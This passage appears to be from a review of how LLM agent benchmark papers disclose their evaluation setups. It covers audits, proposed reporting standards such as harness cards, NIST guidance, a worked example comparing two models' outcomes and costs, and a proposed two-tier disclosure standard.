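Readers can check a comparison for these problems only if the evaluator has published the setup, and many evaluators publish little of it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, describe two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository, they couldn't decide which score to cite. One score came from the official harness and the other from a custom one, and the official harness had since received a new version label.

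### An audit of twelve benchmark papers

Moghadasi and Ghaderi then audited twelve papers, each of which introduced a benchmark. Eight of the benchmarks test agents, including SWE-bench, GAIA and OSWorld. The other four are older static tests such as MMLU, in which a model answers without tools. The audit covered five fields:

- **Identity.** The version of the benchmark, the subset of tasks and the version of the scoring program.
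- **Harness.** Its name and version, the system prompt, the tools, the stopping rule and the exact container image.
- **Inference.** The model, the engine, the sampling settings, the number of attempts and the run date.
- **Cost.** Tokens, tool calls, time or dollars.
- **Failures.** A count for each named kind of failure.

Each field scores 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. A paper's overall score is its average score across the fields that apply to it.

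| Field | Agent benchmarks (8) | Static benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | – |
| Inference | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported what it cost to run the models, and none fully identified its container image. Several gave only a tag, a label such as "latest" that the image's owner can later attach to a different image. Someone who follows the same instructions a year later may get a different environment. A digest prevents this because it is a code computed from the image's contents and changes whenever they do.

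Without the harness field, the agent average would be slightly lower, at 0.36, so the field doesn't pull the average down as Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest. The largest gap is in cost, and uneven scoring explains part of it. The coding benchmark MBPP got full marks for reporting the computing power and emissions of training. SWE-bench got zero, although its paper also reports how long the team trained one of the models. If MBPP had also got zero, the static average would be 0.59 instead of 0.66.

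The audit was a pilot in which one auditor scored each paper once. The scores for OSWorld and MLE-bench may be too low, because a tool that converts papers to web pages failed and the auditor read only each paper's abstract and its code repository's documentation. The audit covers papers that introduce benchmarks, not later papers that report results on them. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a 2025 paper with SWE-bench results would disclose more about its harness than the original paper did.

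### Missing dates, settings and run records

Larger surveys of neighbouring fields have found similar gaps. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that test language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Of the papers they could read in full, only 18.4% gave the evaluation date. Among those about reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on.

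The same survey estimates that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. This matters when comparing model sizes because some of those papers tested a lower-tier model when its developer already offered a stronger one. A reader can then mistake the lower-tier model's failure for a limit of the technology. However, most of these papers are not about agents, and an unreported setting doesn't show that a result is wrong.

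Researchers who release code often don't release records of individual runs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. Of these, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces. A trace shows what the harness and the model did in a particular run, which the code alone doesn't show.

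Reports disclose financial ties even less often. *Audit Cards* (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 and found that only three gave details of how the evaluators were selected, their conflicts of interest or their contracts.

Recent papers can still be vague about the harness. *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes running four models in the "latest stable release" of each developer's command-line tool, which doesn't identify a version without the date of the run. The paper does disclose the hardware, time limit and reasoning effort, and it doesn't rank the models by their averages because long runs vary so much.

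Better disclosure could not have fixed all of the older results. On seven of the nine benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues used, no more than three of the models shared any one harness, and even a perfect description of every setup would not have changed that.

### What the proposed standards cover

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, written mainly for benchmark developers. Under its 13 reporting items, developers should publish the data and the harness, guard against models training on the tasks, and explain what skill the tasks measure. They should also describe known flaws and estimate their effect, report statistical uncertainty, and give results for a non-AI baseline and a trivial agent. None of the ten benchmarks the team assessed met every reporting item.

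The trivial agent is especially useful when some models can barely use the tools. In τ-bench's airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, and the benchmark counts them as solved if the database stays unchanged. An agent that returns nothing therefore scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%. A small model whose calls never parse also leaves the database unchanged, so it could get a respectable score without completing any bookings.

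The harness card from Zhang and colleagues is more specific about the software around the model. It has seven layers:

- **Execution.** The runtime, file and network access, and limits on steps and time.
- **Tools.** The tool list, schema style and format of error messages.
- **Context.** The size cap, and how the harness orders, compresses and retrieves old material.
- **Scheduling.** The agent loop, stopping rule, retries and rollback.
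- **Observability.** What the harness logs, and whether anyone can audit failures afterwards.
- **Verification.** The output parser, schema checks, self-checks and tests.
- **Governance.** Permissions, handling of secrets and points where a human must approve.

The network field would show whether agents could look up the published fixes, and the parser field might explain a model's missing calls. But the card has no field for the system prompt, the harness version or the token limit on a single response. The team's own experiment set that limit at 4,096 tokens, which a reasoning model can easily exceed. The limit is listed in a separate table of model settings.

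A completed card can also be too vague to use. In the paper's worked example, the tool entry begins "Task-relevant tools" without naming any. An entry is specific enough if another team could rebuild that part of the harness from it.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* recommends four diagnostics for benchmarks that compare models with and without tools:

1. Score multiple-choice answers both from the first token and at an answer line, and report the difference.
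2. Run the comparison under several wordings, and report accuracy, the gaps between models and how often each model calls a tool.
3. Repeat it with the tool's output already in the prompt.
4. Report the interface, the runs that stopped at a token or call limit, and the rejected and repeated calls.

Three of these require extra runs, so they are partly rules for designing experiments. The third separates a model that fails to call a tool from one that can't use the result. It works only when the evaluator can produce the tool's output in advance, which isn't possible in a coding task, where the result of the next test depends on what the agent has just edited.

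The table compares the audit's five fields, the reporting part of the checklist, the harness card and the four diagnostics.

| Item | Audit fields | Checklist | Harness card | Diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version and subset | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Harness version | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| System prompt | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Call format | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Step and time limits | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
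| Served precision | No | No | No | No |
| Statistical uncertainty | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Failures by kind | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Cost | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trivial-agent baseline | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tuning effort | No | No | No | No |

None of the four standards is enough on its own for comparing small and large models. All four also omit served precision and tuning effort, either of which can favour one model over another.

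### Official guidance

In January 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, published AI 800-2, a draft that covers agents and gives voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. NIST presented the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and the comment period ended on March 31.

A companion report, AI 800-3, covers statistical uncertainty. NIST applied generalized linear mixed models, a family of regression models, to results from 22 language models and found that this approach often measured uncertainty more precisely than current methods. The three benchmarks it used are question-answering tests, so the report doesn't show how well the approach works for long agent runs.

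International guidance currently doesn't cover agent evaluations. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026) announced the first best-practice document from NAAIMES, a network of institutes in nine countries and the European Union. That document (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes agent evaluations because they raise further questions about harness design, sandboxes and reliability, and it refers readers to AI 800-2 and a protocol from METR. It also excludes the interpretation of results, so it doesn't address when a difference in score justifies a ranking.

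### An example disclosure

As an invented example, suppose an evaluator compares an open 8-billion-parameter model with a large closed model on 200 private bug-fixing tasks.

| Item | Open 8B model | Closed model | Doubt it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Weights at a named commit | API snapshot of September 14 | Another model ran under the same name |
| Run dates | November 3–6 | November 3–7 | An update came between the runs |
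| Serving | vLLM, 16-bit weights, developer's chat template | Developer's API, precision not published | Compression or a wrong template lowered the score |
| Public benchmark score (developer's figure) | 61.2 (61.8) | 79.5 (79.9) | A serving fault lowered the score |
| Harness | Version 3.2, container digest given | Same | The models ran in different software |
| Call format | Native | Native | One model had an unfamiliar format |
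| Prompt | Full text of prompt B | Full text of prompt D | One prompt contained hidden hints |
| Tools | Shell, file editor, submit; no network | Same | One model could look up the answers |
| Limits | 100 steps, 60 minutes, 16,000 tokens per response | Same | One model had more room to work |
| Context window | 131,000 tokens | 400,000 tokens | Lost history looks like poor reasoning |
| Sampling | Developer's recommended settings, reasoning on | Developer's defaults, high effort | A bad setting hurt one model |
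| Tuning | 4 prompts tried on 40 other tasks | Same | One model got more attention |
| Tasks solved in two runs | 78 and 74 | 115 and 117 | One run was lucky |
| Tasks solved in a second harness | 73 | 114 | The gap exists in one harness only |
| Cost per run | $0.48 | $1.01 | A much larger budget bought the higher score |
| Transcripts | Open to vetted researchers | Same | Nobody can check for cheating |
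| Evaluator's interests | Sells hosting for open models | None | The evaluator has a hidden stake |

The disclosure should list the closed model's precision as unknown instead of omitting the row. The serving check partly makes up for this gap, because a badly degraded model is unlikely to match its published score.

The evaluator also reports how all 400 runs of each model in the main harness ended:

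| Outcome | Open 8B model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task | 152 | 232 |
| Submitted a wrong fix | 141 | 139 |
| Reached the step limit | 52 | 21 |
| Filled the context window | 23 | 2 |
| Ended after unreadable calls | 27 | 1 |
| Server fault after retries | 5 | 5 |

The closed model scores 58% and the small model 38%. Nearly the whole gap comes from runs in which the small model never submitted anything, and the two models submitted almost the same number of wrong fixes. A reader who saw only the scores might conclude that the small model writes many more wrong fixes.

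The counts also show that the call format could account for only part of the gap. If all 27 runs with unreadable calls had succeeded, the small model would have scored 45%, still 13 points behind the closed model. The step and context limits could matter more, since they ended 75 of the small model's runs and 23 of the closed model's. The evaluator could test this by repeating those runs with higher limits.

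Even so, the small model is worse at fixing bugs. Of the fixes it submitted, 52% were correct, compared with 63% for the closed model. The true difference may be larger, because the tasks the small model never finished were probably harder than average.

The small model costs less than half as much per run as the large one, but only about a quarter less per solved task ($1.26 against $1.74), because more of its runs fail.

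Reporting failures by kind has exposed faults of this sort. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) used the same prompts and text parsing for every model, but its parser failed on replies from Gemini. The paper reports this as a mismatch between its setup and that model. If it had given only total scores, readers could not have told those failures from bad answers.

### Letting the harness record the setup

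An evaluator doesn't have to write most of this by hand. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements in the twelve papers, only omissions, and conclude that the harness should save the details automatically. They published a template for a shared result file, a program that checks such files, and patches of around 30 lines that make two existing harnesses write one after each run. Their template has no entries for precision or tuning, but these would take only a few more lines:

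```
"serving": {"engine": "vllm", "weight_bits": 16},
"tuning":  {"prompts_tried": 4, "tuning_tasks": 40}
```

The checking program tests only whether each required entry exists and has the right type, so it would accept a temperature of 999. The program makes results easier to compare by computer, but a person still has to judge whether the settings are sensible.

A leaderboard could adopt such a format on its own. Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that maintainers accept the file with each submission, show beside the score which fields the file discloses, and group rows that share a benchmark and harness. The grouping would help readers most on leaderboards that mix harnesses, because they could see which scores are directly comparable.

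### Objections

An author can try five harnesses and publish only the one in which the preferred model wins. The comparison would then mislead even if every entry on the harness card were accurate. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this selection, and that locking the harness would slow innovation. Authors can reduce the problem by stating how many setups they tried and by registering the main comparison before the runs. Readers can check the date of a registration, but they have to trust the author about the number of attempts. A leaderboard that runs every model itself in one harness removes the need for that trust.

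Vendors also have commercial reasons to keep their harnesses private. They can publish a version number, the limits, the tools available to the model and the rules for retries without releasing the code. If a vendor withholds even these, readers should treat the score as a measure of the complete product, not of the model.

Evaluators don't control all the information a report needs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights behind the same endpoint without notice, and that an aggregator such as OpenRouter could, by default, serve versions with different quantization under one name. A run date helps only if the provider keeps a public record of its changes. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a discouraging trend in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose average score fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases.

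Reports should state the harness version because harnesses are updated often. Without it, readers can't tell whether two scores from different months came from the same software. But even when the version is known, the old software may no longer run. Kapoor and colleagues report that several harnesses broke when OpenAI removed one setting from its API for o3 and o4-mini. In such cases, saved transcripts may be the only way to check an old result.

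Transcripts contain the tasks and often correct solutions, so publishing them will inflate later scores if developers train on them. The checklist recommends both open data and measures against contamination, which conflict for this reason. Releasing transcripts adds less risk when the tasks are already public, and Kapoor and colleagues shared all their logs, about 2.5 billion tokens. For private tasks, the evaluator can publish outcome counts and a few transcripts from tasks it will retire, and give vetted researchers access to the rest.

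Small research groups may not be able to afford a crossed design, though the price varies widely. The runs by Zhang and colleagues cost an average of 12 cents each, while those by Kapoor and colleagues cost $1.84. At the higher price, running two models in two harnesses on 100 tasks, twice per task, would cost about $1,500. A group that can't afford this can still record its setup and limit its conclusions to the harness it used.

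Some evidence also suggests that reporting rules change behaviour. de Wynter, in *Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today’s LLM Research*, reviewed more than 2,000 works from 2020 to 2024 and found that conference checklists were effective against some of the problems. But Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a paper could get full marks for disclosure even if it used the wrong benchmark or a model that had been trained on the test.

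### A minimum and a fuller standard

The two tiers below combine the proposals above with the evidence on serving, limits and tuning. No standards body has published them.

The minimum tier mostly requires good records, so a group of any size can meet it:

- the exact model versions, run dates, provider or engine, and served precision, with "unknown" where a developer doesn't publish it
- the benchmark version, the number of tasks, and any excluded tasks with the reason
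- the harness version, full prompts, tools, call format and treatment of unreadable calls
- the sampling and reasoning settings, network access, and limits on steps, time, context, response length and money
- the number of setups tried for each model, and whether the scored tasks were among those used for tuning
- the number of runs, with an interval for the gap between the models
- each model's outcomes by kind
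- new input, repeated input and output tokens, and the total cost
- the evaluator's interests in the result

The fuller tier adds experiments and evidence that outsiders can check:

- a rerun of every model and a second harness for the closest competitors
- several prompt wordings on at least part of the tasks
- a successful attempt to reproduce each model's published score
- the score of an agent that does nothing
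- a main comparison registered before the runs
- a container digest, and transcripts that are public or open to vetted researchers

The minimum tier is enough for a claim comparing two models in one named harness, if the gap between them is much larger than the noise. A claim that one model is better in general, or that a small model can replace a large one, needs the fuller tier. So does any ranking that depends on a difference of a few points.
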